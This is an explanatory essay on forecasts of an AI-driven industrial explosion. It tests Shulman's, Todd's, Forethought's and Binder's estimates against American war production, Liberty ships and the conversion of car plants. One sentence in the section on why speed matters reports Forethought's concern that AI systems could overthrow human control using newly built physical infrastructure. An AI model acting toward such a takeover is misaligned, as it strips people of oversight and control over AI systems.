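# How forecasts of an AI industrial explosion use wartime production and East Asian growth

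## What an industrial explosion is, and what history is asked to show

An industrial explosion is a hypothetical period of rapid, accelerating growth in physical production. It would begin once AI-run machines could make more machines without human labour. The supply of workers has so far limited industrial growth, and money cannot remove that limit because factories cannot make workers. Factories could make robots that do the same work, so an economy could expand its workforce by building more of them. Some researchers expect that physical output would then double every year or faster, compared with roughly every twenty years for the world economy today.

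Nobody has observed such an economy, so writers who want to judge how fast it would grow look to the closest historical cases. They cite the American car plants that switched to making weapons during the Second World War, the building of Liberty cargo ships in the same years, and the decades in which Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China grew much faster than richer countries. How much these cases can establish depends on which part of the forecast they are used to support.

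### The feedback loop

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes robot factories that build more and better robot factories, which in turn build more. The system of factories reproduces as a whole, with each plant making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so no single robot has to copy itself. Some of each year's output becomes new capacity, so the next year's output is larger, and so is the amount available to reinvest.

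Today's economy reinvests far less than it could. Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, attributes this to the fixed workforce. People consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, because additional factories would have no workers. The size of this effect follows from the standard growth equation in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3, where Y is output, L is labour, K is physical capital (the buildings, machines and equipment firms use in production) and A is productivity. If K doubles while L stays fixed, output rises by a factor of 2^0.3, or about 23%. Raising output by another 23% takes twice as many new machines as the first increase did. If investment can also buy labour, in the form of AI and robots, L and K double together and output doubles too.

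This alone gives steady exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time. In Forethought's account, growth accelerates because experience makes robots easier to make, and when they become twice as easy to make, the robot population grows twice as fast. Erdil and Besiroglu get acceleration from research, because a richer economy funds more of it, which raises A. As long as new ideas do not become too much harder to find, output then grows in proportion to Y^c with c above 1, and each doubling is shorter than the last. Binder deliberately excludes both effects by holding production methods fixed, so his result is better read as an initial growth rate than as a full trajectory.

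The loop can operate before automation is complete. Binder gives the example of an economy in which humans must still do one task in twenty. Workers freed by robots from the other nineteen can move to the remaining one, so production can grow twentyfold before labour runs short again. This calculation rests on the assumption that people can retrain and move.

### The premise, and why the speed matters

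All of this assumes AI that can do most physical work, on real sites and at a competitive cost. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reported that the best robot-control system could succeed at least 80% of the time on 43% of the tasks in five benchmarks, up from 25% of tasks three months earlier. Robots were still slow, and most tasks on real robots remained unsolved.

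Binder thinks the gap will close more or less by itself once AI can do every remote job, since such a system would already have the spatial reasoning and real-time control that a robot needs. The hardware is old, and operators have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. Steve Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, is much more skeptical. He points out that a demonstration video may show the one success in a hundred attempts. Repeated benchmark trials address that problem, but benchmark conditions are still far from those of a night shift in a foundry. In any case, the growth estimates only cover how fast production would rise once the premise holds, and they give no date for it.

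The speed matters economically because it determines how soon abundance could arrive. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. A tenfold rise is a little over three doublings, which would take under four years if output doubles every year and about 66 years if it doubles every 20 years.

Faster growth has a starker effect on relative military power. If two countries of equal size follow the same growth path, with one L years ahead, and output doubles every T years, the leader produces 2^(L/T) times as much as its rival. In Binder's example, a two-year lead with a one-year doubling time gives the leader four times its rival's production. With a twenty-year doubling time, the same lead gives it 7% more. A head start that matters little in today's economy could therefore decide a war in a much faster-growing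 one, provided the leader does not run short of materials or energy first.

In Forethought's podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world combined, and suggest that having twice a rival's GDP might be equivalent to thirty years of technological advantage. Binder adds that this prospect makes restraint hard to sustain, since a country that rejects the robots lets one that uses them build a larger industrial base. Forethought separately worries about speed, because many of the ways AI systems could overthrow human control depend on new physical infrastructure, which a fast explosion would supply sooner.

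### Doubling times, stocks and flows

Historical sources usually give production year by year, while forecasts usually come as doubling times. The annual production multiplier, m, is one year's output divided by the previous year's. After t years of steady growth output has risen by a factor of m^t. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for t gives

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln m.

Erdil and Besiroglu, for instance, define explosive growth as world output more than 30% above its highest level in any earlier year. Comparing with the earlier peak excludes recoveries from disasters. At this threshold, output grows by a factor of m = 1.3 a year, so it doubles in 12 × 0.693 / 0.262, or about 32 months. An economy whose output doubles in twelve months is growing far faster than the usual threshold for "explosive".

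A doubling time means little unless one knows which quantity is doubling. The stock of robots is the number that exist, and the flow is the number that factories make in a year. Suppose the world has 10 million robots, factories make 5 million a year, and none wear out. After two years there are 20 million, so the stock has doubled even though yearly output has not grown. If output stays flat, the next doubling takes four years and the one after that takes eight. Someone who saw only the first two years of stock figures could easily mistake this for exponential growth.

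The opposite mistake is easier to make with wartime figures, which are mostly flows, such as aircraft, tanks or ships per year. When a car plant switches to aircraft, yearly aircraft output can rise sharply while the country's stock of factories barely changes. A steep rise in weapons production is therefore weak evidence about how quickly industry can duplicate itself. Under long, steady exponential growth, the stock and the flow eventually double at the same pace, so the distinction stops mattering. It matters most at the start of a build-up, when the historical comparisons are also most apt.

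GDP is a third quantity. Binder does not convert his physical output figures into GDP, because machines that make everything would make most goods so cheap that today's prices would no longer be a sensible measure.

### The main works

Eight works carry most of the argument, and they appeared in this order:

- 2023: Carl Shulman, a researcher on advanced AI, asks on the Dwarkesh Podcast how long a set of computers, robots and factories would take to produce another such set.
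- 2024: 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* has him answering objections, including doubts about the doubling time and about whether governments would permit so much construction.
- January 2025: Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, estimates how many robots the world's car plants could make.
- March 2025: *GATE* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, is an economic model in which investment buys computing power, computing power automates work, and the extra output pays for more investment.
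- April 2025: AI 2027, a fictional scenario with research notes, has superintelligent AI directing the conversion of factories to robots.
- May 2025: Forethought estimates the first doubling time of the robot stock from factory accounts and robot costs.
- April 2026: Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, project yearly robot output from past surges in production and from the supply of parts.
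- August 2026: Binder calculates the growth of a fully automated economy from US government tables of what each industry buys from every other.

The eight forecasts do not all describe the same event. Denain and Rivière assume that human engineers, managers and workers run the factories, and they mostly set aside robots building robots. Their figures therefore describe the build-up before an industrial explosion and are not directly comparable with Binder's. The forecasts are also not independent of one another. Forethought credits Binder, among others, with suggesting one of its two methods, and AI 2027 refers readers to Forethought's analysis, with which it broadly agrees. Several of the forecasts arrive at a doubling time of about a year, but because of these links their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests.

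Many economists would reject the whole range. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an earlier and more technical series by Binder, notes that most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. Erdil and Besiroglu, who take the case for explosive growth seriously, put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about 50%.

### Three uses of a precedent

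A forecaster can use a past case to supply a growth rate, to show that existing plants can switch products quickly, or to set a lower or upper bound on what is possible. The same war can be used for any of these purposes, but each requires different evidence.

Forecasts depend most on history when they take their growth rate from it. Denain and Rivière look at demand shocks, which are sudden, large rises in what buyers or governments want, and measure how much faster production grew afterwards. They then apply that speed-up to robots. The result depends on the reference class, the past cases a forecaster treats as similar enough to the future one. Denain and Rivière say they don't know whether their set makes the estimate too high or too low. Demand for capable robots could exceed anything a war has produced, but wartime governments could order whole industries to change over, and a robot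 boom might not have that authority behind it.

Shulman uses the war to support a more modest claim. He proposes converting car plants to make robots, and cites American wartime industry as proof that factories can be converted on this scale within several years, "without the aid of superhuman intelligence and management". One well-documented case is enough to show this, if the old and new products are close enough to share machines, skills and suppliers. But conversion is a one-off gain, because once all the car plants are making robots, further growth has to come from new factories. A successful conversion raises the level from which the feedback loop starts, but does not show how fast the loop will then run.

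Lower and upper bounds drawn from history need more care than they usually get. Todd treats the sustained growth of large companies as a "lower bound" for robot production. But a growing company can hire staff and buy parts from a much larger economy around it, while an industrial system that is doubling all at once cannot. Forethought relies less on similar evidence, citing the rapid doubling of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars as a check on estimates it has already reached by other means.

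The growth rates of whole countries are no better as an upper limit. AI 2027 lists China's growth among its reference points, and East Asia's growth is the fastest that large economies have achieved. But these countries were catching up by adopting technology and methods already used in richer ones, and they all depended on human workers. An industrial explosion is assumed not to depend on them. Shulman and Forethought therefore look for an upper limit in how quickly insects and other organisms multiply, rather than in economic history.

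These uses can be separated by checking whether the estimate changes when the precedent is removed. Denain and Rivière would lose one of their two projections without the demand shocks, but would keep the one based on factory building times and parts. Shulman would have to argue from engineering alone that car plants can make robots if he couldn't cite the war. Forethought's number would not change without the smartphones and solar panels, because it is calculated from factory accounts.

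## What American war production did from 1940 to 1945

In May 1940, as France was collapsing, President Franklin Roosevelt called for 50,000 military aircraft. American factories had delivered about 2,000 in 1939. The economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets estimated that the country lacked the capacity to meet the target, as Ilzetzki recounts in *Learning by Necessity* (2023), a study of wartime aircraft plants. The country made nearly 100,000 aircraft in 1944 alone.

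Some of this output came from converted factories and some from new ones, which took much longer to reach full production.

### From cars to weapons

In 1940 the car industry kept making cars and took military orders as extra business. Chrysler agreed in August to build 1,000 tanks for the Army, and put up a new plant for them outside Detroit instead of clearing a car line. Packard signed a contract in September to make the British Merlin aircraft engine. In December Walter Reuther, an official of the car workers' union, proposed using the industry's idle machines and floor space to make 500 planes a day. The manufacturers answered that most of their machines were too specialised for aircraft work, and the government did not adopt the plan. The same difficulty applies to Shulman's and Todd's robot estimates, which depend on how much of a car plant a robot maker could use.

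American mobilisation had hardly begun when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, calculates that barely 5% of defence spending from 1940 to the end of the war had occurred by then. Apart from machine tools, almost nothing was yet rationed. Car makers built about 3.8 million passenger cars in 1941, although the government began ordering cuts late that summer.

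Carmakers switched to war production abruptly. The government froze sales of new cars at the start of January 1942, and the last civilian cars left the lines on 10 February. The industry made about 223,000 cars that year, nearly all before that date, and 139 in 1943.

Firms then retooled plant by plant. They stored the machines that could make only one car part and fitted the general-purpose lathes, presses and grinders with new tools and fixtures. They also had to order machines they had never needed before, retrain their workers and find suppliers for unfamiliar parts.

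How long a company took to convert to war production depended mostly on how closely the new product resembled the old one. Cadillac finished its first M5 light tank about 55 days after its last car. The M5 had more in common with a car than most weapons did. It ran on two Cadillac car engines with Cadillac's automatic transmissions, so the company already knew how to make the most complicated parts.

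Car makers reported producing about $29 billion of war goods, roughly a fifth of the national total. These included some 450,000 aircraft engines, 27,000 complete aircraft, tanks, guns and huge numbers of trucks. Field dates the peak of the country's economic mobilisation to November 1943, 21 months after the last civilian car was built.

### Willow Run

Ford built Willow Run, the most famous car-industry war plant, as a new factory rather than converting a car plant. Early in 1941 Charles Sorensen, Ford's head of production, visited Consolidated Aircraft in San Diego, where workers were building the B-24 heavy bomber by methods closer to a workshop's than a car factory's. He proposed building one an hour on a moving line. Ford broke ground on farmland west of Detroit in April 1941, and the government paid for the plant.

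Ford's Willow Run plant completed its first bombers in September 1942, 17 months after groundbreaking. It had finished only 56 by the end of the year, and people jokingly called it "Will It Run". The plant reached its intended rate of roughly one bomber per working hour, or more than 400 a month, in the spring of 1944, three years after groundbreaking.

Much of the delay came from applying car production methods to a bomber whose design kept changing. Ford had cut hard steel dies, which suit long runs of a single design. The Army Air Forces revised the bomber in response to combat, and a revision could make a set of dies useless. Ford also struggled to find and keep tens of thousands of workers in an area with little housing. It eventually moved some of the work to other plants.

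The government helped by agreeing to buy standard models and alter them elsewhere. Ilzetzki writes that this was done across the industry, with factories delivering identical aircraft and separate modification centres adapting them to what the Army or Navy wanted.

Ford made about 8,700 B-24 bombers, including about 1,900 shipped as kits for other firms to assemble. Its Willow Run plant took 17 months to produce a first aircraft and 36 months to reach full output. The longer figure is the relevant one when using Willow Run to forecast yearly production, because finishing one bomber is little evidence of how many a plant can make.

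### How much came from new plants

Wartime statistics sorted output by type of weapon and factories by owner, so they give no exact national split between converted and new plants. The pattern for individual products is still clear enough. Trucks came largely from existing vehicle plants. The car industry made 27,000 complete aircraft, only about 9% of the national total, and a large share of those came from Willow Run. Aircraft companies made most of the rest, in plants that they or the government had greatly enlarged or built new.

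Car firms made more than half of the country's aircraft engines, but not necessarily in car plants. Chrysler, for example, built one of the world's largest factories in Chicago to make engines for the B-29 bomber. Tank production was more mixed. Chrysler's purpose-built plant made about 22,000 tanks, a quarter of the wartime total, while American Car and Foundry, a maker of railway cars, made about 15,000 light tanks.

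By Field's figures, government-owned factories and equipment equalled about 8% of privately owned manufacturing capital in 1941, 27% in 1942, 41% in 1943 and 50% in 1944. The government therefore owned a third of the country's manufacturing capital in 1944, when around 40% of manufacturing went into munitions. The two shares are not directly comparable, since government money also paid for plants making materials such as synthetic rubber and for new machines inside old private factories. Even with a large allowance for this, new capacity must have produced much of the output that popular accounts credit to the conversion of existing factories.

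Conversion still gave the new plants managers, toolmakers and networks of parts suppliers from the car companies, though these contributions are hard to see in a capital account. Ford could not have attempted Willow Run without them. A robot maker that took over a car company's buildings without its staff and suppliers would get the less valuable part of the company.

### Aircraft and tanks by year

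Official figures for military aircraft and tanks, rounded here, and the annual production multipliers they imply show how uneven the expansion was.

| Year | Aircraft | Multiplier | Tanks | Multiplier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1940 | 6,000 | – | 330 | – |
| 1941 | 19,400 | 3.2 | 4,050 | 12 |
| 1942 | 47,800 | 2.5 | 25,000 | 6.2 |
| 1943 | 85,900 | 1.8 | 29,500 | 1.2 |
| 1944 | 96,300 | 1.1 | 17,600 | 0.6 |
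| 1945, to the end of the war | 46,000 | – | 12,000 | – |

The four multipliers correspond to doubling times for yearly aircraft output of about 7 months, 9 months, 14 months and 6 years, so no single rate describes the whole war. A forecast based on the 1941 rate would come close to the fastest robot scenarios, while one based on the 1944 rate would show ordinary industrial growth. Denain and Rivière's multipliers for fighters and tanks reduce series like these to before-and-after comparisons, so they depend heavily on which years are chosen.

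The early growth rates are high partly because output started so low. The country built more than 300,000 aircraft between 1940 and the end of the war. By Field's count, only one in twelve of them was complete at the time of Pearl Harbor, and those were seldom the largest or most expensive.

The late rates are low partly because the military wanted less. Tank output fell in 1944 after the Army cut its orders. According to a War Production Board report that Ilzetzki quotes, each quarterly aircraft schedule in 1944 was lower than the one before, partly because combat losses had been lower than planners expected. The slowdown therefore does not show that the factories had reached a physical limit, and demand would not fall so soon if buyers wanted billions of robots.

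Counting aircraft also treats a small trainer and a four-engined bomber as equal. Between January 1942 and the wartime peak, hours worked and factory floor space in the aircraft industry both grew by a factor of about 2.5, while the number of aircraft produced grew by a factor of 3.5. Ilzetzki puts the implied rise in productivity at about 35%. Measured by weight, productivity rose about 250%, because the industry was shifting towards much heavier planes. Neither measure is obviously right. Forecasts of robot numbers have the same problem if a warehouse cart and a humanoid each count as one robot.

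The contrast between flow and stock is even larger. Yearly aircraft output rose fivefold from 1941 to 1944. If privately owned manufacturing capital stayed roughly level over those years, Field's percentages imply that the total stock grew by 39%, from 108 to 150. At that pace, the stock would take more than six years to double. Field's own estimate for 1941 to 1948 has manufacturing capital growing by 6.75% a year, fast enough to double in about ten years.

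The United States was using steel and labour to make bombers and shells, which can't be used to produce other goods, rather than trying to duplicate its industry. An economy aiming for growth would have used that steel and labour to make machine tools.

### Did the war make factories more productive?

If factories learn quickly under pressure, a surge in demand for robots would lead each worker and machine to produce more, which would partly meet that demand. Many economists have believed that factories learned this way during the war. Unit costs fell steeply for one weapon after another, and as a result "learning by doing", in which costs fall as producers gain experience, became a standard idea in textbooks.

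Ilzetzki (2024), in *Learning by Necessity*, found that government orders raised productivity in aircraft plants, most of all where capacity was tightest. Earlier estimates are hard to interpret because the government gave more orders to plants it expected to perform well, so a plant with many orders and high productivity might have been productive from the start. In the data from Ilzetzki's 2023 working paper, plants that built up the most experience had already been more productive in the preceding twelve months.

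He gets around the problem by separating the military's choice of aircraft type from its choice of factory. The military's need for more bombers or more fighters depended on the course of the war, but its choice of plant depended partly on how well each plant was doing. He therefore predicts the demand facing each production line from the output of all other plants making the same broad type, and uses only the predicted part of the variation in demand. The data cover 61 plants and 83 aircraft models, and include monthly reports on the hours that went into the last plane delivered.

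Each additional 1% of demand raised a plant's output per hour by about a third of a percent within a year. If the same relationship held for a doubling of demand, which is a large extrapolation, output per hour would rise by about 26% and the plant would still need nearly 60% more labour. Plants that were already using their capacity heavily at the start of the war had productivity gains 60% to 100% larger than the others.

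Productivity rose because firms replaced near-handmade production with assembly lines and standard parts, busy plants moved about 10% of their production hours to outside suppliers within six months of a rise in demand, and managers worked to reduce absenteeism. Longer running hours do not explain the gains. The median plant's use of capacity peaked at 52% of round-the-clock operation at the end of 1942, compared with about 35% in normal times, and then fell while productivity kept rising.

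Alexander Field looks at the same war and sees a decline. His measure is total factor productivity, the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital cannot explain:

productivity growth = output growth − 0.7 × labour growth − 0.3 × capital growth.

Productivity in American manufacturing fell by 1.4% a year from 1941 to 1948, after growing by about 3% a year from 1929 to 1941. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023) gives steeper falls during the war, of 3.7% a year from 1941 to 1944 and 5.1% a year from 1941 to 1945. These figures measure output as value added, which is what factories sold minus the goods and services they bought, adjusted for inflation.

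The −1.4% arises because capital grew more than three times as fast as output. Field finds that output per hour hardly changed between 1941 and 1948, so output and labour grew at nearly the same rate, g. The equation then reduces to 0.3 × (g − 6.75), and a result of −1.4 requires g to be about 2% a year, against 6.75% for capital. The country had paid for a great deal of plant that brought little lasting benefit, much of it designed for weapons that nobody ordered after 1945.

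Field attributes this to the changing product mix. Factories had to stop making things they knew how to make, learn to make weapons, and then switch again. From 1942 there were also shortages, firms hoarded materials, and production lines stopped and started as parts ran out. Most of what workers learned applied to only one product, and the country stopped making most of those products before the war ended or soon after.

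He illustrates the measurement problem with a hypothetical plant that builds B-24 bombers at falling cost, then replaces its special tools and switches to B-29s, whose cost is much higher at first and then falls. Costs decline in almost every month, but whether the plant has become more productive overall depends on how many B-24s a B-29 is worth. The B-29 cost about three times as much on average, and no market test could show how much of the difference was better quality and how much was inflation. Wartime statisticians assumed that munitions prices were flat.

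This uncertainty also affects Field's wartime figures, so he puts most weight on comparing 1941 with 1948. The economist Robert Gordon remains unconvinced. But some evidence from other periods supports Field. A 1946 government study found that output per hour in American manufacturing was lower in 1919 than in 1914, and Valerie Ramey and Matthew Shapiro found that later military build-ups reduced manufacturing productivity in their first years.

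The two findings are compatible. Ilzetzki compares production lines while each makes a single model, so he leaves out the losses from switching models. He also drops lines that ran for less than six months or made fewer than 100 aircraft, which would include many false starts. His method removes any change that affected all lines at once, so it cannot show whether manufacturing as a whole improved. Field's totals include these losses but cannot show how well a plant did once it was running steadily.

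This makes a stable design important for robots. A factory that produced the same model for years could achieve gains like those in Ilzetzki's aircraft plants. If designs changed every few months, as they might when the technology is improving fast, constant retooling could cancel much of the gain from experience.

### Liberty ships

American yards built about 2,700 Liberty ships, plain cargo vessels based on a British design, between 1941 and 1945. Most of these yards were new, so here too the output came more from building new facilities than from converting existing ones. The first ship, the *Patrick Henry*, took 244 days from the start of building to delivery. By 1943 a typical ship took about six weeks. One yard launched the *Robert E. Peary* in under five days in November 1942, but it did so for publicity and had assembled much of the ship beforehand.

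Building time per ship fell by a factor of nearly six, but labour fell by a factor of only about two, from more than a million hours for early ships to about half a million for later ones. Yards must therefore have been putting more than twice as much labour into each ship per day, which they could do because welding and prefabrication let crews work on many sections at once. The fall in building time is therefore a misleading measure of how much cheaper ships became.

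Economists long attributed the fall in hours per ship to experience. In a 1945 study of wartime shipyards, Allan Searle found that hours per ship dropped by 12% to 24% each time the number of ships built doubled. With a 20% drop per doubling, a yard would halve its hours per ship by about its eighth ship and halve them again by about its sixty-fourth.

Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used National Archives records to collect data on investment in the yards and the quality of the ships, which earlier studies had missed. If a yard gets more cranes and welding equipment while its workers are gaining experience, a calculation that leaves out the equipment will overstate the effect of learning. Thompson found that estimates of the learning rate were sensitive to the new capital data, and that part of the measured productivity gain came from lower ship quality.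 Welded Liberty hulls were known to crack, and a few ships broke in two.

Yards still learned from experience, but how much they learned is much less certain than it looks from the fall in labour hours. Experienced yards also slowed down when they changed products. When yards switched from Liberty ships to the faster Victory class, some temporarily laid off workers or had them rebuild the slipways.

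None of the main forecasts of an industrial explosion appears to use any of this in its calculations. Forethought, Binder, Shulman and Todd all start from other material. The oldest industry tables in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, from Binder's technical series, date from 1947. Denain and Rivière's wartime cases are American fighters, American and Soviet tanks, and synthetic rubber.

A Liberty ship figure would fit most naturally in Forethought's estimate of how quickly robots get cheaper with experience, but Forethought relies on studies of other industries. It expects the robot population to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. Searle's range implies that labour hours per ship halve after about 2.5 to 5.4 doublings of the number of ships built. Hours are only part of cost, but the ship data would have supported the slower half of Forethought's range,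 and Thompson's correction for capital would imply even slower improvement.

Ilzetzki notes that learning curves from wartime aircraft and ship production helped motivate theories in which growth comes from within the economy, through experience and innovation. Robert Lucas used the Liberty ships this way in *Making a Miracle* (1993), which tried to explain South Korea's economic miracle.

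## Estimates from converting car factories: Shulman and Todd

Carl Shulman and Benjamin Todd both argue that the world's car factories, if converted, could make about a billion robots a year. Their estimates are closely related. Todd posted his on the forum LessWrong as *Once robots can do physical jobs*, and told readers there that anyone who had followed Shulman for years would find little new in it.

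Shulman treats a billion robots a year as an early stage in the growth of a machine economy that would later double within months. Todd mostly discusses how soon factories could reach that rate, not the growth that might follow.

### From human hands to a machine economy

Shulman made his argument in Patel's 2023 interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. He assumed that AI had already automated AI research, leaving systems equivalent to hundreds of millions of researchers with far too few machines to control. Factories were making only hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year, and he expected hands to be the scarcest part.

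Shulman begins with AI directing human workers, because people already have hands. A worker would wear a smartphone on a headset, and AI would watch the job and give instructions. Even in a factory, he says, workers spend much of their time looking and deciding, and he guesses that hand movements make up about 10% of the work. With AI doing the rest, office workers could move to manual jobs, and a rich country could have about ten times as much manual labour. Untrained workers in poor countries could also work at the level of highly skilled ones. He suggests that productivity could rise five- or tenfold, if one ignores the time needed to build tools for everyone.

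This is a large omission. In the growth equation that Erdil and Besiroglu use, multiplying labour by ten while holding capital fixed multiplies output by 10^0.7, or about five. But the equation describes an economy that has had time to rearrange its equipment. In the first few months, output would rise by less, because ten well-instructed workers would still have to take turns on one lathe.

The next step is to convert existing industry. Shulman compares the robot industry, which has revenue in the tens of billions of dollars, with the car industry, which makes over 60 million cars a year and takes in more than $2 trillion. If converted car plants produced the same mass of machinery as they do now, they could make a billion human-sized robots a year. A robot industry ten times the size of today's car industry, or about a third of the current world economy, could make 10 billion a year.

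These robots would then replace the people doing manual work. They could work around the clock, so once there were nearly as many robots as people, humans would contribute little to physical work. After that, growth would depend on how quickly the machine economy could copy itself.

Shulman uses the war only as a precedent for converting factories, and he takes no output figures or growth rates from it. He says the wartime conversion took several years, but he expects the whole first phase, from AI-directed workers to robots that together produce more than human physical labor, to take less than a year. His forecast therefore depends on better management by AI to move faster than the wartime precedent.

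A year later, in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, the host, Rob Wiblin, said listeners might find the whole picture too strange to be likely. Shulman answered with examples of supply growing very fast to meet demand. Wartime mobilisation was now only one of these, and the others included ChatGPT, new varieties of maize, Tesla and Amazon.

Wiblin was unsure about the example of companies, because they draw trained people and equipment from a larger economy. The same objection applies to the wartime example, because aircraft plants hired workers from other industries and from outside the workforce.

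Shulman replied by asking how fast each input could double. He argued that skills would not hold growth back, because software can be copied, and that computing power had already grown a millionfold over a few decades. That left physical machines, which would be a serious problem if machine tools took more than a year to make their own mass in new ones. He added that Tesla had become a large part of world demand for its kind of battery, so its suppliers must have built new capacity rather than just diverting batteries from other customers. He thought makers of chips and chip-making equipment expand slowly mainly because they fear demand will collapse after they invest.

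This is a good answer about Tesla's batteries, but it moves the argument away from precedent. The argument now depends on how quickly machine tools can make more machine tools, which the wartime record does not measure.

### How Shulman gets a doubling time of months

Shulman derives his doubling times from how long a robot would take to pay for itself. He starts with a factory worker who earns $50,000 a year, or about $25 an hour for 2,000 hours. A robot that did the same work for all 8,760 hours in a year would produce about $219,000 of value. If it cost $50,000, it would pay for itself in 2.7 months.

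Shulman warns that a financial return differs from a physical one. A company normally spreads the cost of a factory over about ten years. If the whole industrial system is to double in one year, it has to build an entire factory for that year's output, so the capital cost counted against each robot rises about tenfold. He expects savings to offset this, because he thinks larger production runs, better technology and the removal of labour costs could make a robot at least ten times cheaper.

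The result depends heavily on those savings. As a simplification, suppose that the whole $50,000 price is capital cost, so that building fast raises it to $500,000 before any savings:

| Cost reduction | Cost of a robot | Payback time |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | $500,000 | 27 months |
| 3 times | $167,000 | 9 months |
| 5 times | $100,000 | 5.5 months |
| 10 times | $50,000 | 2.7 months |

A reduction of only 2.3 times would keep payback under a year, so the argument holds even if savings are much smaller than Shulman expects. Its weaker assumption is the value of the work. Employers pay $25 an hour when labour is scarce, and billions of robots would end that scarcity. If an hour of robot work were worth $5, payback would take nearly 14 months even with the full tenfold saving. Shulman acknowledges that financial and physical returns would diverge, and he treats the wage comparison as a first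 step towards estimating the physical replication time, which Forethought and Binder try to calculate more directly.

In the 80,000 Hours interview he applied the same reasoning to chips and energy. An AI chip that cost about $30,000 and did work worth $100 an hour would pay for itself in 300 hours, or under two weeks of continuous use. Building chips quickly would raise their price. TSMC, the largest contract chip maker, had yearly revenue of about $70 billion and plant and equipment worth about $100 billion. To cover both its usual costs and the full value of that plant from one year's sales, it would have to charge about 2.4 times as much. Customers could absorb the increase because the chips would pay for themselves so quickly.

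Shulman cites studies in which the best-placed solar panels return the energy used to make them in about two-thirds of a year. A tenfold improvement would cut this to just under a month, which is roughly how he gets his one-month doubling time for energy. He thinks a tenfold gain is modest because the price of solar panels has fallen from about $1,800 per watt in the 1950s to about $1. But price is only indirect evidence, because panels can get much cheaper without a matching fall in the energy needed to make them.

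Wiblin also questioned whether anything so complicated could double in months, since larger and more complex organisms tend to reproduce more slowly. Shulman accepted that the trend is real but attributed much of it to the difficulty of finding food and, in humans, to the years each person spends learning. Developers train an AI system once and then copy it, so a new robot could start work fully skilled. This removes the delay for learning, but somebody still has to mine the ore, cast the metal and assemble the machine.

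None of these calculations uses the war. Shulman would arrive at the same doubling times if Detroit had gone on making cars until 1945.

### Todd's estimate by weight

Todd first asks whether anyone would want a billion robots a year. In early 2025 he put the price of a humanoid robot at about $100,000 and production at perhaps 10,000 a year. He assumes that costs fall by 20% with each doubling of production, as they did for solar power. A thousandfold increase in production is about ten doublings, which would cut the price to about 11% of its starting level (0.8^10), or around $10,000. He thinks a humanoid could eventually cost $2,000 because it contains much less material than a car.

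A $10,000 robot that worked continuously for three years would cost about 40 cents an hour. Todd adds maintenance, which roughly doubles the figure, and 3 cents for electricity. Running the AI might cost $10 an hour at first, but he expects better algorithms to make this negligible within six years. The total would then be under $1 an hour.

This part of the estimate is fairly robust. Todd notes that the cost reduction per doubling has ranged from 5% to 40% across industries. At 5%, the robot would still cost about $60,000 after ten doublings, or about $4.60 an hour including maintenance, far below wages in rich countries. But Todd explicitly makes demand conditional on the robots being able to do the work.

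He then estimates how many the car industry could make:

robots per year = (90 million cars × 1,500 kg × 0.5) ÷ 80 kg ≈ 840 million.

The cars weigh 135 billion kg in total, and the factor of 0.5 allows for losses in conversion. Todd rounds the answer up to a billion. Shulman also reaches a billion, but from 60 million cars, which leaves almost no room for such losses. With Todd's factor of 0.5, Shulman's figure would be about 560 million.

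The calculation estimates how many robots car plants could make each year if they were fully converted. It assumes that they could make half a kilogram of robot in place of each kilogram of car, or about nine robots in place of each car.

Prices suggest that this is optimistic. Shulman's figures for the car industry imply revenue of about $22 per kilogram of car, while Todd's $100,000 humanoid costs $1,250 per kilogram, more than fifty times as much. Shulman, however, says that cars are worth "somewhat less" per kilogram than high-end robots, and argues that AI would save most of the wage bill. An industry with $2 trillion in revenue could make 20 million robots at $100,000 each, or 200 million at $10,000. It could make a billion only if the price fell to $2,000, which Todd expects at the end of the process.

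Factory floor space supports the same conclusion. Denain and Rivière estimate that a humanoid factory makes about 0.09 robots per square foot each year, while a car factory makes about 0.1 vehicles. At that density, the plants that now make 90 million cars a year would make about 80 million robots, a tenth of Todd's figure. The evidence is weak because the robot density comes from a single factory, run by the robot maker Agility. That factory was making only 150 to 500 humanoids a year, and Denain and Rivière based their estimate on 60% of the company's target of 10,000. A mature factory might make many more robots per square foot.

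Applying Todd's method to 1941 gives another rough check. The 3.8 million passenger cars made that year, at 1,500 kg each and with half the weight lost in conversion, would have been enough for nearly 170,000 heavy bombers of 17 tonnes. The United States never made 100,000 aircraft of all sizes in a year. Car firms were also making tanks, trucks and engines, so the comparison is not exact, but weight would have been a poor guide to how many bombers Detroit could build.

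### Parts, batteries and repairs

Readers on LessWrong raised several of these problems, and Todd answered most of them. One reader pointed out that people would still want cars, so not every plant would convert. Todd replied that half the plants could still make half a billion robots, a difference that hardly matters in an estimate meant to be right only to the nearest power of ten.

Others objected that a humanoid has many more motors and joints than a car of the same weight. One suggested that a robot might need twice as much processing per kilogram as a car on average, and ten times as much for a few parts. Todd agreed that a factor of two was reasonable and said he should have included it. He added that many robots would be lighter or not humanoid, and that lighter parts are apparently easier to handle.

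Each correction is small on its own, but they multiply:

| Assumption | Robots per year |
|---|---:|
| Todd's calculation | 840 million |
| Half the plants convert | 420 million |
| All plants convert, with twice the processing per kilogram | 420 million |
| Half the plants convert, with twice the processing per kilogram | 210 million |
| All plants convert, at Denain and Rivière's output per square foot | 80 million |
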